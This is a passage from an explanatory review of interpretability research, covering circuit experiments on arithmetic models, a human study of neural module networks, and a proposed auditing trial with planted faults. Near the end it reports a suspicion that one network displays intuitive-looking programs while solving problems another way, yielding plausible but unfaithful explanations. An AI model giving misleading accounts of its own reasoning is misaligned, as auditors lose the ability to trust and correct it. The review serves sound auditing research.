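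The map was less complete for subtraction. In a six-digit model that could do both operations, the identified parts retained only about half the accuracy on positive answers and 37% on negative ones. The researchers had missed about ten attention heads because each was redundant. Changing one had almost no effect, but changing a group of them together changed the digit every time. An auditor who switches off one part at a time could miss bypasses for the same reason.

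Quirke and colleagues also tested something close to a fixed module. They copied a working addition circuit into a larger model and trained that model to subtract as well. In some runs they restored the copied weights every 100 steps, hoping to keep the model easier to interpret, but this lowered accuracy. When the copied weights could change, most models quickly became accurate at both operations, but the copied parts took on new functions. In one model, 42 of the 48 copied parts helped with addition and 40 helped with subtractions that had positive answers. An auditor who relied on the original labels would have missed the parts' role in subtraction.

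This is strong experimental evidence, but not proof. The most detailed tests covered four models, and Quirke and colleagues make no claims about large language models.

### Whether people audit better

A module may pass every test and still not help an auditor. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, asked people to judge a neural module network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. They trained one version with example programs and another without. They compared these with MAC, a network that also works in steps but has no separate modules.

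Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform saw 200 examples from each network. Each example showed which words and parts of the image the network focused on at each step. The workers rated how clear the steps were from 1 to 4. In a separate task, they predicted whether the network's answer was right without seeing it. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions | Network's own accuracy |
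|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, trained with example programs | 3.47 | 54.5% | 96.5% |
| Modules, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 98.9% |

People found the module networks much clearer than MAC, though MAC's displays were also longer, with 12 steps each. The evidence that modules helped people predict failures is weak. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points, so only the 62.5% result is clearly better than guessing, and the difference between that result and MAC's could be due to chance.

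The network with the clearest steps also had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to display intuitive programs like its training examples while solving the problem in some other way. That would make its explanations plausible but unfaithful. The difference between the two module networks could also be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues don't report how many workers took part. We can also learn little about fixed modules from their results, because training determined what most of the modules did. Only a few simple ones, such as those for "and" and "or", had no learned weights.

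None of these studies gave people two networks that were identical except for a fixed module. The counting experiment by Subramanian and colleagues came closest, because it changed only the counter, but it did not measure how well anyone audited the networks. Koh and colleagues compared how accurately concepts could be read from models with and without a bottleneck. For X-rays, the typical concept error was 0.53 with the bottleneck and 0.68 with probes on an ordinary network. But the bottleneck models had trained on concept labels, and their label predictors were learned rather than fixed.

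A direct trial seems feasible. Researchers could train two versions of a model to similar accuracy, one with a multiplier and one without, and plant similar faults in both, such as misreading a 7 as a 1 in certain sentences. Two groups of auditors would then have equal time to find the faults. If the effect were as small as the gap between 56.5% and 62.5%, the trial would need about 1,050 independent judgements per network for an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly five times as many as Hu and colleagues collected.
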